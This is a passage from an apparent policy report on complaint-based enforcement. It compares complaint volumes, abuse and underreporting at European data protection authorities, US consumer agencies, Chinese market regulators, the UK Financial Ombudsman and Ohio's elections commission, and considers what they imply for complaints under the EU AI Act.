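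One way to compare the two effects is to count the submissions that passed an official's first check. Three bodies have published enough figures to do this. The third is the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about maladministration in EU institutions. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* (2026) gives the Ombudsman's figures for 2025 and the changes from 2024, which lets readers calculate the 2024 figures.

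| Body | Submissions, 2024 → 2025 | Passed the first check, 2024 → 2025 | Share, 2024 → 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irish commission | 11,091 → 16,160 | 2,986 → 3,681 accepted as complaints | 27% → 23% |
| EDPS | 663 → 2,858 | 108 → 133 admissible | 16% → 5% |
| European Ombudsman | about 2,270 → nearly 3,500 | about 410 → 492 inquiries opened | 18% → 14% |

The Irish figures for accepted complaints come from The Story and are slightly higher than those in the annual report. The three checks are also quite different, so the shares are not comparable between bodies. But in each, the share of submissions that passed fell while the number that passed rose by about a fifth to a quarter.

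The Irish commission received 5,069 more submissions than in 2024 and accepted 695 more complaints. About one in seven of the additional submissions therefore led to an accepted complaint, compared with roughly one in four submissions in 2024. At the EDPS, the equivalent figure was about one in 90. The Irish estimate may be too low because the commission was still assessing some cases from the second half of the year.

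Much of the surge was noise, but not all of it. The amount of noise depends on how easily a chatbot can send people to the wrong office. The EDPS has a very narrow remit, but its name suggests a broad one, so both people and chatbots can easily mistake it for the right office. Many of the people who wrote to it may have had a good case against their bank or employer and only needed to send it to a different authority. An AI Office that handles some deepfake complaints and leaves others to the authorities of 27 countries should expect the same problem.

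The Irish surge looks less dramatic over a longer period. The commission accepted 3,583 complaints in 2021, only about 3% fewer than in 2025. It accepted 13,817 between May 2018 and the end of 2020, or about 5,300 a year. Changes in how it classifies cases may explain some of this. Still, the commission has accepted this many complaints before, and only the number of people contacting it is unprecedented.

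None of this measures how accurate the complaints are, because authorities accept a complaint after checking its subject, not whether it is true. Austria's authority, for example, completed 3,403 complaint proceedings in 2025, 2,332 of them with a decision, but E+H's summary doesn't give the number decided in the complainant's favour. Testing whether chatbots have made complaints less accurate would require comparing the share that authorities upheld before and after the rise, for the same kinds of complaint. Cohen-Sasson's study of American court filings came closer to such a test, and in it the apparently AI-drafted cases failed somewhat more often.

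### Complaints that serve another dispute

Bavaria's authority is more concerned about people who use data protection to win other disputes than about false complaints. Its president, Michael Will, describes complainants who want an insurer to change a report on their fitness for work, who want a witness's statement deleted in a child custody dispute, or who are in dispute with an employer that has dismissed them.

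For these people, a complaint has an advantage over a lawsuit because a company must cooperate with the data protection authority, whereas in a civil case it can leave its opponent to prove the claim. Some complainants evidently hope that the trouble of an official inquiry will persuade the company to give in. Will reports that such cases more often lead to objections, disciplinary complaints against officials and further lawsuits. In some, complainants have insulted or threatened staff.

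The Irish commission sees a similar pattern. In 2025, 42% of the complaints it received were about requests for access to personal data, and it says most of these had another underlying problem, such as a failing relationship with an employer, a dispute over money or bad customer service.

This is abuse in the sense that the complaint is tactical, but unlike a false copyright notice sent to hurt a competitor, the complaint may be valid. A dismissed employee may want her file mainly to put pressure on her former boss, who may still have broken the law by withholding it. Will acknowledges that EU case law currently allows people to use their data rights in this way. An authority that rejected complaints from everyone with a second motive would lose many accurate ones.

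AI transparency rules could be used in the same way. A rejected job applicant who wants a settlement might complain that the employer didn't disclose its hiring software, because an official inquiry would take up the employer's time. The applicant wouldn't need to invent anything. Whether chatbots suggest such a complaint will probably depend on how easy it is to file and whether the authority has to respond. A GDPR complaint is more attractive than one under Article 85 on both counts.

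### What authorities give up

A duty to handle complaints leaves an overloaded authority with few ways to save time. Austria's data protection authority received about 1,900 more complaints in 2025 than it completed. At that year's pace, it would need nearly seven months to clear that excess, longer than the six months Austrian law allows for a decision. Its budget is due to fall from €6.1 million to €5.9 million in 2026.

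The authority has responded by putting complaints first, because people have a right to an answer. It will open an investigation on its own initiative only if it has a concrete suspicion of a serious violation. It has also reduced the legal information it provides and limited its telephone hours. These last two measures may be self-defeating, since people who can't get advice from the authority may ask a chatbot and then file a complaint.

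Fewer own-initiative investigations mean less protection against violations that victims can't see. In September 2025, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that an unnamed company was selling precise location data from people's phones. The phones' owners could hardly have complained, because they didn't know about the sales. The Irish commission had staff free to follow up the television programme, which allowed it to identify the company and get it to stop processing Irish users' location data.

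Will has suggested that the law should let authorities choose which complaints to pursue, as German prosecutors can with some offences. Article 85 already gives this freedom to the authorities that enforce the AI Act.

That freedom may be less useful where the same office enforces both laws. The EDPS, for example, is also the market surveillance authority for AI systems in the EU's institutions, although it plans to keep the two functions separate. If an office with both jobs runs short of staff, it has a strong reason to handle GDPR complaints first, because those complainants can sue it if it does nothing.

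People can also choose to complain about AI under the GDPR if the complaint involves their own data. noyb did so on behalf of a man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as a child murderer, and Hamburg's authority has fined a company for not being open enough about automated decisions on credit card applications. A politician who appears in an unlabelled deepfake could also use the GDPR, since her face and voice are personal data, but a viewer deceived by the video would have to rely on Article 85 of the AI Act.

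## Consumer agency records: repeat filers, paid firms and rivals

Europe's data protection authorities fall behind because their staff must examine every valid complaint. Two American consumer agencies each receive more than six million complaints a year but don't investigate them individually. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) pools them as information, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) forwards them to the companies concerned.

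### Pooling and forwarding

The FTC stores complaints in Consumer Sentinel, a database that only law enforcement agencies can search. The FTC's *2024 Consumer Sentinel Network Data Book* (2025) counts 6.5 million reports for 2024 and explains that the agency doesn't intervene in individual disputes. Someone who reports a fake online shop can't expect the FTC to get their money back. But if 300 other customers have reported the same shop, an investigator can find all the reports with one search, and the FTC says many of its investigations start this way.

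No one has to answer each report, so the FTC can seek more of them. In 2025 it added 70 data sources and 32 member agencies, according to its *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2026). A single false report does little harm in such a pool, though a coordinated batch could still mislead an investigator looking for patterns. Underuse also remains a problem. In The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*, an FTC official describes reported losses as only a fraction of the real ones.

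The CFPB, which supervises banks, lenders and other financial companies, sends each complaint to the company concerned, usually within a day. The company has 15 days to reply, or 60 if it sends an interim answer first. It then reports whether it paid the customer, gave some other relief such as a corrected record, or only explained itself. It can also return the complaint unanswered for certain reasons, including suspected fraud.

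This system handles a large volume of complaints by giving most of the work to companies. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) says that the agency forwarded almost six million complaints in 2025, or about 16,400 a day, and that only 0.03% of the year's complaints were still waiting for the agency by early March. But each company judges the complaints against it, which is a weakness. The system also attracts people who can profit from a company's response, because the company has to respond before anyone has checked whether the complaint is true.

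Article 85 of the AI Act is closer to the FTC's design. Forwarding complaints to the party accused might still suit some AI transparency rules, since a shop that learns its chatbot doesn't identify itself can fix the problem the same day. But a campaign that deliberately left the label off a deepfake is unlikely to admit it when asked to respond.

### The surge in complaints about credit reports

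Three large credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, keep files on how Americans repay their debts. An error in a file can cost someone a loan, a flat or a job. Complaints about credit reports and similar files have driven almost all of the CFPB's growth:

| Year | All complaints to the CFPB |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 352,400 |
| 2021 | 994,000 |
| 2023 | 1,657,600 |
| 2024 | 3,187,900 |
| 2025 | 6,635,400 |

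About 5.8 million of the complaints in 2025, or 88%, concerned credit or other consumer reports, more than 37 times as many as in 2019. Other complaints roughly quadrupled over the same period, to about 830,000.

There were fewer complainants than these totals, because one online form can produce complaints against up to four companies. A person who disputes a single debt may complain about all three credit bureaus and the lender at once.

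The CFPB blames much of the increase on credit-repair firms, which charge people to improve their credit records, and on newer businesses that try to raise scores by disputing accurate entries. It also mentions social media influencers who urge their followers to complain, and AI tools that can file complaints for people.

The best evidence of bulk filing is the complaints that companies sent back in 2025. Companies returned 469,800 because they suspected fraud by the consumer, 63,200 because an unauthorised third party was involved, and 302,200 as duplicates. The CFPB leaves the duplicates out of its totals.

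But these are the companies' own judgements, and a company that returns a complaint does not have to answer its substance. A single credit bureau made over 90% of the returns for suspected fraud. Since people often complain about all three bureaus, that bureau probably looks harder for fraud or is quicker to allege it, rather than being the target of nearly all the fraud. Company policy has changed the figures before. According to the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025), all three bureaus began giving mostly administrative responses in 2021, then went back to addressing most complaints in 2022.

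Similar wording is even weaker evidence. Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026) describes software that credit bureaus use to reject batches of complaints that share phrases. The software may catch complaints based on a credit-repair firm's template, but also those from unrelated people who asked ChatGPT for the same kind of letter. The bureaus use templates too, and the CFPB has tracked nearly identical replies that one bureau sent more than 1,000 times.

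### How many of these complaints are genuine?

The CFPB has said that fictitious claims have overwhelmed its complaint system, according to WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB* (2026). Its own figures also support a more favourable view of the complaints. The three credit bureaus closed 2.1 million complaints with non-monetary relief in 2025, usually a change to someone's credit report, up from 1.3 million in 2024. Of all the complaints about credit or consumer reports that the CFPB forwarded to companies, 40% ended in such relief and 51% in an explanation.

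The 40% should not be read as precision. The CFPB found that companies had been using different definitions of relief. A bureau may also delete an accurate entry because checking it would cost more than the entry is worth. An explanation doesn't prove that the complainant was wrong, since the company wrote it. To find the real share, an independent reviewer would have to check a random sample against the underlying accounts, as Urban and colleagues did with copyright notices.

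The trend resembles the one at the Irish Data Protection Commission. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of complaints that the three bureaus closed with relief rose by 800,000, but their share of all complaints the CFPB received fell from about 41% to 32%. So the surge probably brought in many people with real errors on their credit reports, and an even larger number of weak or repeated complaints.

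The CFPB has responded by making complaints harder to file. Since 4 February 2026, its website has told people to dispute an error with the credit bureau and wait 45 days before complaining, according to National Mortgage News' *CFPB warns consumers about filing credit bureau disputes*. Orrick's *CFPB announces changes to address 'flaws' in consumer complaint system* (2026) lists further changes the agency announced in June, including two-factor login, a request that third parties disclose their role, and a plan to check addresses. The CFPB is also considering letting credit bureaus return complaints from people who haven't disputed the error first. Meanwhile, it has proposed a consumer response team 40% smaller than at the start of 2025.

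The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, objects that people who want to complain about a mortgage or a debt collector also see the new notices. NCLC (2026) calls the statements that people must agree to "onerous and legally dubious". In a statement from Americans for Financial Reform, the centre's Chi Chi Wu argues that nothing in the law that created the CFPB requires people to contact the credit bureaus first. The CFPB relies on a different law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which sets up the dispute process. That law requires the agency to pass on complaints from people who appear to have used the process already, but this requirement does not clearly bar everyone else from complaining.

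The new rule also poses a practical difficulty. About 90% of complainants say they have already disputed the error with the credit bureau. Experian finds an earlier dispute in its records at least as often as consumers report one, but Equifax finds one only about 37% of the time and TransUnion about 30%. If bureaus could return complaints for lack of an earlier dispute, a person's chance of getting an answer might depend on which bureau kept better records.

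Identity checks would do more against impersonators than against paid firms, because a credit-repair company can ask a willing client for the login code. The checks also can't screen out false complaints, since a person who passes them can still dispute an accurate debt.

### China's professional claimants

The closest precedent for complaints about missing AI labels comes from China, where "professional claimants" look for products with faulty labels or advertising, buy them, and demand compensation. If a shop advertises honey with a superlative that advertising rules forbid, a claimant might buy twenty jars, then report the shop or offer to keep quiet for a payment. He may also sue for punitive damages, which can exceed what the honey cost him.

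Official statistics don't count professional claimants separately, but they show the system's scale. According to Huanqiu's *2025年消费者投诉举报呈现十大特点*, market regulators accepted 20.4 million consumer complaints in 2025, up 9.3%. They also handled 6.1 million reports of violations, up 11.4%, including 905,000 about advertising. The most common subjects of complaints were after-sales service and product quality, so most complaints were probably ordinary disputes.

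The national market regulator tightened its complaint rules on 15 April 2026. Zhao (2026) reported for the Xinhua news agency that the rules now forbid abusing the right to complain for improper gain and require complainants to give their real identity and a factual basis. Regulators will refuse a complaint from someone who submits false material, uses another person's name or won't cooperate with an identity check. An official at the regulator said some claimants plant, swap or fake goods to extort money from shops.

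Shanghai had already gone further. In October 2025, eight city bodies agreed on signs that distinguish a profit-seeking claimant from a consumer. The Shanghai Municipal Government lists these among others:

- buying far more than a household needs, or buying again after noticing the fault
- complaints written to a template, or several complainants who share a phone number
- ten or more filings a year with city departments, or 30 or more on the national complaints platform
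- demands for money over a label or advertisement that caused no harm

Officials weigh the signs together, so a tenth complaint doesn't automatically make someone a professional. People the city judges abusive go on a list of abnormal complainants and may get a mark on their public credit record. The Shanghai Administration for Market Regulation's *对市十六届人大四次会议第1290号代表建议的答复* (2026) says these measures have begun to reverse the growth in such filings, but gives no numbers.

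In the claimants' defence, many of the violations they find are real. The honey seller, for example, did use the forbidden word. Shanghai's list of signs of bad motives includes buying a product despite a known labelling problem, which presupposes that the problem exists. According to its *对区十七届人大八次会议第076号代表建议的答复* (2026), the Shanghai Putuo District Administration for Market Regulation refuses to accept professional claims, but it also plans to give businesses 4,000 compliance guides on risky wording, with training on advertising and price labels. Businesses would need this help less if they already followed the rules. By making careless labelling expensive, the claimants have done some of the inspectors' enforcement work.

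However, these claimants choose targets whose faults are easy to prove, and those faults are often harmless. A business that pays a claimant privately may also leave the label unchanged for the next customer. In *对区十七届人大八次会议第076号代表建议的会办意见* (2026), the Shanghai Putuo District People's Court promises leniency for minor label faults that mislead nobody and that the business corrects promptly, and severity for violations that affect food or product safety. The court also searches for a claimant's other lawsuits across the country and examines why the claimant bought the product.

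Some AI transparency rules would be just as easy to police for profit. Software could open thousands of company chat windows, ask a few questions in each and record which chatbots never disclosed that they were machines. It could also check which developers had published no training-data summary. Complaints based on such a search could mostly be valid and still be abusive if the person behind them wanted to be paid to keep quiet.

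The incentive is weaker in Europe, because Article 85 offers complainants no money. A professional complainant would have to get money from the company by threatening to report a breach that could bring a large fine. A small firm might well pay, even though the authority could still learn of the breach another way.

Counting complaints wouldn't reliably identify abusive filers. noyb's batch of 101 complaints about data transfers would have exceeded either of Shanghai's thresholds, although the group was pursuing a legal question that affected millions of users. A demand for private payment is a much better sign of abuse than the number of filings, but the authority may never learn of the demand unless the company reports it.

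### Paid representatives at the UK Financial Ombudsman

The UK Financial Ombudsman Service settles disputes between consumers and financial companies at no charge to consumers. Claims-management companies and some law firms bring cases for consumers in return for a share of any compensation. Unlike Chinese professional claimants, these firms represent a real customer in each case. But bringing a weak case used to cost them little, while the financial company had to pay the ombudsman a fee of several hundred pounds.

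The Financial Ombudsman Service publishes how often it upholds complaints, meaning that it changes the outcome in the consumer's favour. This is closer to a measure of precision than anything the CFPB has, because the ombudsman is independent of both sides. The figures below come from its *Charging professional representatives* and exclude a large group of disputes about car-finance commissions.

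| | 2024/25 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases from professional representatives | 85,230 | 7,117 |
| Cases brought without one | 156,533 | 178,215 |
| Upheld, with a professional representative | 25% | 37% (April to December) |
| Upheld, without one | 35% | 30% (April to December) |

In both 2023/24 and 2024/25, people who complained to the Financial Ombudsman Service without professional help won more often than people who had it. In 2023/24, the service upheld 38% of the cases that consumers brought directly, across all products, and 31% of those with professional representation. In 2024/25, representatives abandoned 19% of their cases, while people acting without them abandoned 1%. Representatives that risked little by losing evidently sent in many cases without checking them properly.

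The kind of dispute may explain part of the gap. Representatives brought 13,200 complaints about unaffordable lending in the last three months of 2024 alone, and such complaints may be harder to win than a dispute about a stolen card. At an uphold rate of 25%, roughly 21,000 of the year's represented cases still had merit. Some of those customers might never have complained if a firm hadn't approached them.

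The pattern reversed after April 2025, when the ombudsman began to charge professional representatives for each case beyond a small free allowance. Their caseload fell by 92% and their uphold rate rose above that of other complainants. The new rate may change, because 38% of the represented cases from 2025/26 were still open when the ombudsman compiled the figures. Car-finance disputes, which the table excludes, were also on hold for much of the period. Volume remained low between April and June 2026, when professional representatives brought 1,800 cases, or 3% of the total, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service (2026).

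Claims firms take a share of their clients' compensation, so they are unlikely to pursue complaints about an unlabelled video that cost its viewers no money. They might pursue complaints about undisclosed hiring software if the same facts supported a discrimination claim. A firm could then report the missing notice for hundreds of applicants at once, hoping the employer would settle.

### Election complaints in Ohio

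Damaging an opponent is enough reason for a political rival to file a complaint, even without compensation. Ohio used to make it a crime to spread a false statement about a candidate during a campaign if the speaker knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Anyone could complain to the state's elections commission.

If a complaint arrived shortly before an election, a panel of the commission normally held a hearing within three days. The panel decided only whether there was "probable cause", a low standard of proof, to send the case to the full commission. It didn't have to hear evidence and could decide without the accused present. The hearing was public, and the commission had to notify the media. A criminal penalty could follow only after the full commission found a violation by clear and convincing evidence and a prosecutor won a conviction.

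A campaign often needed only the first step, a finding of probable cause, to benefit from a complaint. Ohio's attorney general, DeWine (2014), told the US Supreme Court in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Ohio Attorney General Michael DeWine* that many voters took such a finding as the state's verdict that a candidate had lied. According to the commission's files, complainants dropped a great many of these cases after the election, and DeWine suspected that many had planned to do so from the start. His warning is especially credible because his office was defending the same law in court.

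The Supreme Court case began in 2010, when Congressman Steven Driehaus complained about the Susan B. Anthony List, an anti-abortion group. The group had said that by supporting the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, he had voted for "taxpayer-funded abortion." A panel found probable cause, but Driehaus lost the election and withdrew his complaint, so the commission never ruled on whether the statement was false.

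In June 2014 the Supreme Court decided unanimously that the group could challenge the law (SCOTUSblog, *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus*, 2014). The Court did not decide whether the law was valid, but it noted the risk that political opponents would file complaints and that a target may have to spend time and money on lawyers in the last days of a campaign.

A federal appeals court struck the law down two years later. Judge Cole (2016), in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus*, accepted that Ohio had a compelling interest in fair elections, but found that the law served that interest badly. The commission could not reject frivolous complaints before the hearing, and it could make people pay for filing them only after the accused had gone through a hearing. Even a trivial falsehood could start the process, and a final decision might come too late to help voters.

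Candidates could use the same tactic under a rule requiring labels on political deepfakes. Ten days before an election, a candidate might report a rival's genuine video as an unlabelled fake and announce the complaint to the press. Article 85 doesn't give him a quick public hearing, the most damaging part of the Ohio process, but the press could still accurately report that a regulator had been asked to examine an alleged deepfake. The rival would then have to spend part of the remaining ten days proving that her video was real.

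An authority that announced a quick preliminary view to help voters would recreate Ohio's problem. If it said nothing until it had finished investigating, a real deepfake might circulate unlabelled until after the vote. Under the earlier version of Ohio's law, the commission made no ruling until its investigation was complete.

Speed and fairness conflict less when the evidence is easy to check. Whether Driehaus had voted for taxpayer-funded abortion depended on how one interpreted a long, complicated statute. Whether a camera recorded a speech is a narrower question, and the campaign may be able to answer it within hours by producing the original file or other recordings of the event. An authority could reasonably rule on such a case before an election. It would have much more trouble with a video that its maker calls obvious satire, because Article 50 allows a lighter form of disclosure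 for obvious satire and the two campaigns would disagree about whether the joke was obvious.

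## Studies of who complains and who does not

The records of consumer and data protection agencies cover only people who complained. If an agency receives few complaints from an industry or a neighbourhood, companies there may be obeying the law, or people may be keeping quiet about violations. To find out which, most researchers compare complaints with an independent estimate of violations, such as a survey of workers or a list of fraud victims. A study of New York City instead used repeat reports of the same incident.

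### Violations at work

The Wage and Hour Division of the US Department of Labor enforces the federal rules on minimum wages and overtime. *Improving Workplace Conditions Through Strategic Enforcement* (Weil 2010) reports that 76% of the division's investigations in 2008 began with a complaint. Weil, an economist, had earlier worked with Amanda Pyles to compare each industry's complaints with its violations. They took the complaints from the division's case records and estimated violations from the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey that asks households about their work. These estimates don't depend on workers complaining, or even knowing that the law entitles them to more.

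One conservative estimate put the number of overtime violations at about 130 for every complaint. The ratio varied greatly between industries, so complaints were a poor guide to which industries were worst. *Exploring the Complaints and Compliance Gap under U.S. Workplace Policies*, which covers workplace safety law as well as wage law, found that employers' compliance explained only a small part of the pattern of complaints. An agency that follows complaints will therefore spend too much time on some industries with few violations and neglect others where violations are common but workers are afraid to speak up or don't know their rights.

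One complaint can help a whole workforce, so the figure of 130 doesn't mean that 129 violations go uncorrected. San Francisco's labour office resolved 278 cases in a year and recovered money for 6,845 workers, about 25 workers per case, according to a 2020 Rutgers study.

A newer survey asked the same people about both violations and complaints. *Labor Standards Compliance and Worker Complaints* (Weil, Costa and Schneider, 2026) found that 38% of American retail and food service workers had experienced a violation. Of the workers who had, 26.5% complained to someone, mainly their managers, and 1.4% reported the violation to a state or federal agency.

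These numbers depend heavily on what counts as a violation. In the Shift Project's *Compliance and the Complaint Gap* (2024), a survey of 980 service workers in California, 91% said they had experienced at least one violation in the past year. California law goes further than federal law, and the survey included missed rest breaks and problems with paid sick leave. Many of these workers may have thought a missed break was too trivial to report.

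Weil and colleagues link workers' silence to fear of retaliation. They also found that unionised workers were eight times as likely as other workers to complain to the government, although workers who join unions may be readier to complain for other reasons.

*Complaint-Driven Enforcement of Labor Regulations* (Grittner and Johnson, 2020) provides stronger evidence about fear, using complaints to OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency. In 2005, immigration officers in North Carolina posed as OSHA officials, called construction workers to a mandatory safety meeting and arrested those who were undocumented. Complaints then fell sharply at the state's workplaces with many Hispanic workers but hardly changed elsewhere.

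Grittner and Johnson's main analysis used Secure Communities, a national programme that made local police share the fingerprints of people they arrested with the immigration authorities. Counties joined at different times between 2008 and 2013, so they could compare counties that had joined with those that hadn't yet. They estimate that the programme cut complaints by at least 18% and raised serious injuries by at least 16% in an entirely Hispanic workforce, relative to one with no Hispanic workers. Most workplaces fall between these extremes, so the typical effect would be smaller. Where a union represented the workers, the programme had no effect on complaints or injuries.

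The rise in injuries suggests that employers took less care once they expected fewer complaints. Underuse can therefore cause violations as well as hide them. If nobody complains about undisclosed hiring software, an employer has less reason to disclose it.

### Fraud victims

When the authorities take a fraudulent company to court, they may obtain its customer database, which lists nearly everyone it cheated. Raval (2018), in *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?*, compared such lists from nine cases with the complaints about the same companies in Consumer Sentinel, the FTC's complaint database. Five of the cases show how widely the results varied:

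| Case | Victims | Average loss | Complaints per 1,000 victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Case B" (company not named) | 12.3 million | about $40–90 | 0.35 |
| Ideal (payday loan applications) | 2.0 million | about $30–40 | 0.70 |
| WinFixer (computer security) | 304,000 | about $60 | 3.5 |
| AdvStrategy (business opportunity) | 11,400 | about $2,200 | 28 |
| MoneyNow (business opportunity) | 1,800 | about $2,800 | 144 |

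As the complaint inequality predicts, people who had lost thousands of dollars complained far more often than people who had lost the price of a meal out. But even in the MoneyNow case, about six in seven victims don't appear in the complaints. Complaint rates for fraud in general are probably lower, because Raval included only companies with at least 150 complaints, which excluded frauds that few or no people reported.

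*To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021) found a much higher rate in FTC-sponsored surveys, with victims complaining to someone other than family or friends in about 45% of cases. That figure is not limited to complaints to agencies, and the surveys could count only victims who realised they had been defrauded.

Raval also matched victims and complainants to their postal districts. After adjusting for income, education, age and other local characteristics, he estimated that complaints per victim would be 61% lower in an entirely Black district than in one with no Black residents. The equivalent difference for Hispanic residents was 43%. These comparisons are between places, so they don't prove that an individual Black or Hispanic victim was less likely to complain than a white neighbour.

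Raval then tested several explanations for the gap. It remained large even when victims lost thousands of dollars, which counts against the idea that those in these districts stayed silent because they hadn't noticed the fraud or didn't know where to complain. People who lose that much would notice and have good reason to find out. Distrust of government also fits poorly, because complaints to the private Better Business Bureaus showed the same pattern. Raval found limited evidence for a more general lack of social trust. In a national survey, 39% of white respondents thought most people could be trusted, compared with 16% of Black and 17% of Hispanic respondents.

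An agency that maps its complaints without correcting for differences in who complains can badly misjudge where the harm is. Raval (2019), in *Which Communities Complain to Policymakers?*, found that heavily Black areas filed only slightly more complaints per person than areas with few Black residents. When he weighted the complaints using results from nine cases, the estimated rate of fraud in heavily Black areas was more than three times as high.

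### Repeat reports to New York's 311 line

New Yorkers can report fallen trees, potholes and similar problems to the city's 311 service. The city has no complete list of fallen trees, so nobody can compare reports with actual falls the way Raval compared complaints with victims. Ten reports from a neighbourhood could mean that ten trees fell and residents reported them all, or that 100 fell and residents reported only ten.

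Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, solved this problem by looking at how often different people report the same incident. Their method works as follows:

1. Somebody reports a fallen tree. This establishes that the incident exists, but not how long the tree had been lying there.
2. The researchers start counting from that moment and leave out the first report. Every incident in the data has a first report, so including it would make all neighbourhoods look quicker than they are.
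3. They stop counting when the city inspects the tree or starts work on it, or after a fixed period, which was 100 days in the main analysis.
4. For each type of incident and neighbourhood, they divide the number of repeat reports by the total number of days they counted. This gives the reporting rate, λ, in reports per day.
5. They calculate the average delay before the first report as 1 ÷ λ.

Suppose that two neighbourhoods each report ten fallen trees, and the city takes ten days to inspect each one, which gives a total of 100 days in each neighbourhood over which to count repeat reports. If residents of the first neighbourhood make 50 repeat reports, their rate is 0.5 a day and a fallen tree goes unreported for two days on average. If residents of the second make ten, their rate is 0.1 a day and the average delay is ten days. These rates and delays can be calculated without knowing how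 many trees actually fell.

The method assumes that reports follow a Poisson process, meaning that people report independently of each other and at a steady average rate. Liu and colleagues removed repeat calls by the same person and adjusted for the type of problem, the condition of the tree and the risk it posed. They also tested their estimates on storm damage, whose approximate time is known.

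They applied the method to 223,416 requests about street trees between 2017 and 2020. These are the estimated average delays before the first report:

| Problem | Manhattan | Queens |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard, tree in poor condition | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
| Illegal damage, tree in poor condition | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
| Root, sewer or sidewalk problem, tree in fair condition | 111.3 days | 221.2 days |

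Queens residents took about twice as long as Manhattan residents to report each kind of problem. Reporting was faster in densely populated districts and in those with higher incomes, more college graduates and more white residents. The differences between kinds of problem were much larger. People took about 50 times as long to report a root or sewer problem as a hazardous tree, partly because root and sewer problems are less urgent and partly because the damage is often underground.

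Delay matters even more for content that spreads quickly. In the same model, the chance that nobody reports an incident that lasts *T* days is e^(−λ*T*). If an unlabelled video circulates for a week before people lose interest, a community with a rate of 0.5 reports a day would miss about 3% of such videos, while one with a rate of 0.1 would miss about half.

### Reasons for not complaining

PPC Land's *Most Dutch people do not know their rights when algorithms decide* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,480 people that the Dutch data protection authority conducted in April 2025 and published a year later. Of the respondents, 19% said that an organisation had made a decision against them that it couldn't explain, such as rejecting a job application or blocking an account. Among that group, 44% complained to the organisation, 5% contacted the authority and 39% didn't complain at all. The question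 didn't establish whether a computer had made the decision, and the respondents may not have known.

For the other survey, which covers privacy in general, Australia's privacy regulator (OAIC) questioned 1,504 adults. OAIC's *Privacy concerns and dispute resolutions* reports that 64% had been concerned about how an organisation handled their personal information. OAIC's *ACAPS 2026 Infographics* (2026) shows that 52% of all adults had a concern but didn't raise it. Only 12% raised one, so fewer than one in five people with a concern took it even to the organisation responsible.

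| Reason for not complaining | Netherlands | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Did not know they could complain | 31% | not reported |
| Did not know how or where to complain | 27% | 40% |
| Saw no point, or thought it would make no difference | 18% | 56% |
| Too hard or time-consuming | not reported | 51% |
| Not serious enough | 20% | 25% |
| Worried about negative consequences | not reported | 10% |

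The two surveys covered different experiences, so their percentages are not directly comparable. But in both countries, people often did not complain because they did not know how, and publicity could reduce that problem. Publicity would do less for the Australians who expected nothing to change, because they may well have been right. Only 9% of those who did complain chose "resolved to my satisfaction" as the best description of what happened, while 19% had given up before the end.

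Many people are also wrong about their rights. In the Dutch survey, 37% didn't know that they can ask for a human to intervene in certain automated decisions, and 37% believed they had a right "not to be treated by a computer", which the researchers had made up. Such mistakes can lead people to stay silent about real violations or to complain about lawful conduct.

The Dutch figures may understate the problem. Only 15% of the people the researchers invited completed the questionnaire, and they belonged to a panel of citizens who had volunteered to answer surveys. Such people are probably more willing than average to contact an authority.

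### How far the findings apply to AI transparency rules

Viewers of an unlabelled deepfake and applicants ranked by undisclosed software usually have no record that would reveal the violation, since the missing disclosure is what would have alerted them. An underpaid worker, by contrast, can compare her payslip with her hours, and a fraud victim can find the charge on a bank statement.

People's guesses don't make up for this. When the Dutch survey described someone who sees advertisements for party supplies after shopping for them online, 87% of respondents thought an algorithm was probably responsible. Only 39% suspected one when the survey described someone whom several large companies had rejected for jobs. *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026), also from the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, finds that the use of AI in recruitment is rising strongly, so suspicions about job rejections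 will be justified more often.

Someone who does become suspicious can sometimes find out what happened. PPC Land describes Jason, a Dutchman who had waited years for social housing without being invited to view a property. He asked for his personal data and learned that software had miscalculated his income and excluded him at the first stage. But most people wouldn't think to ask, and only 36% of the survey's respondents thought an algorithm was a likely cause in a situation like his.

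The fraud cases are a better guide to how people act when each of them suffers only a small harm. Suppose that people complained about missing AI disclosures at the lowest rate in Raval's study, 0.35 per 1,000. An unlabelled deepfake that misled two million viewers would still lead to about 700 complaints, more than enough to alert an authority. An employer that secretly used software to screen 300 applicants would receive 0.1 complaints on average, so the authority would hear about only one such employer in ten. The actual rate may be even lower, because fraud victims can hope to get their money back, while a viewer or applicant may have no loss that could be refunded.

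Fear of retaliation probably matters less for viewers than for workers. It's less clear how much it matters for job applicants. They have no job to lose, but they may want to apply to the same company again or worry that other employers will hear of the complaint. Having to give their names on a form like the AI Office's won't reassure them. Applicants also rarely know each other, so they can't compare experiences as colleagues can, and they seldom have a union to complain for them.

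The 311 method could suit a customer-service chatbot that never identifies itself, because many customers encounter it independently. An authority would have to record every repeat complaint about the same chatbot, even those it considers redundant. The method would work badly for a famous deepfake, since people who read about a complaint may copy it, and it can't measure underreporting of a kind of violation that nobody has ever reported. False alarms are also a problem. An inspector can confirm that a tree has fallen, but if viewers keep reporting genuine videos as fakes, their community will seem better at reporting violations than it is.

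These studies are too pessimistic a guide to some transparency rules. A competitor or campaign group can notice a missing training-data summary without being harmed by it, and a politician who appears in a deepfake has far more at stake than the victims Raval studied, most of whom lost less than $100.

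## What has happened where AI rules relied on complaints

The evidence from workers and fraud victims suggests that hardly anyone will report undisclosed hiring software. We can check that prediction in New York City, which began enforcing Local Law 144, a transparency rule for hiring algorithms, in July 2023. California and Texas have newer laws, which differ in who complains and what effect complaints have.

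### What Local Law 144 requires

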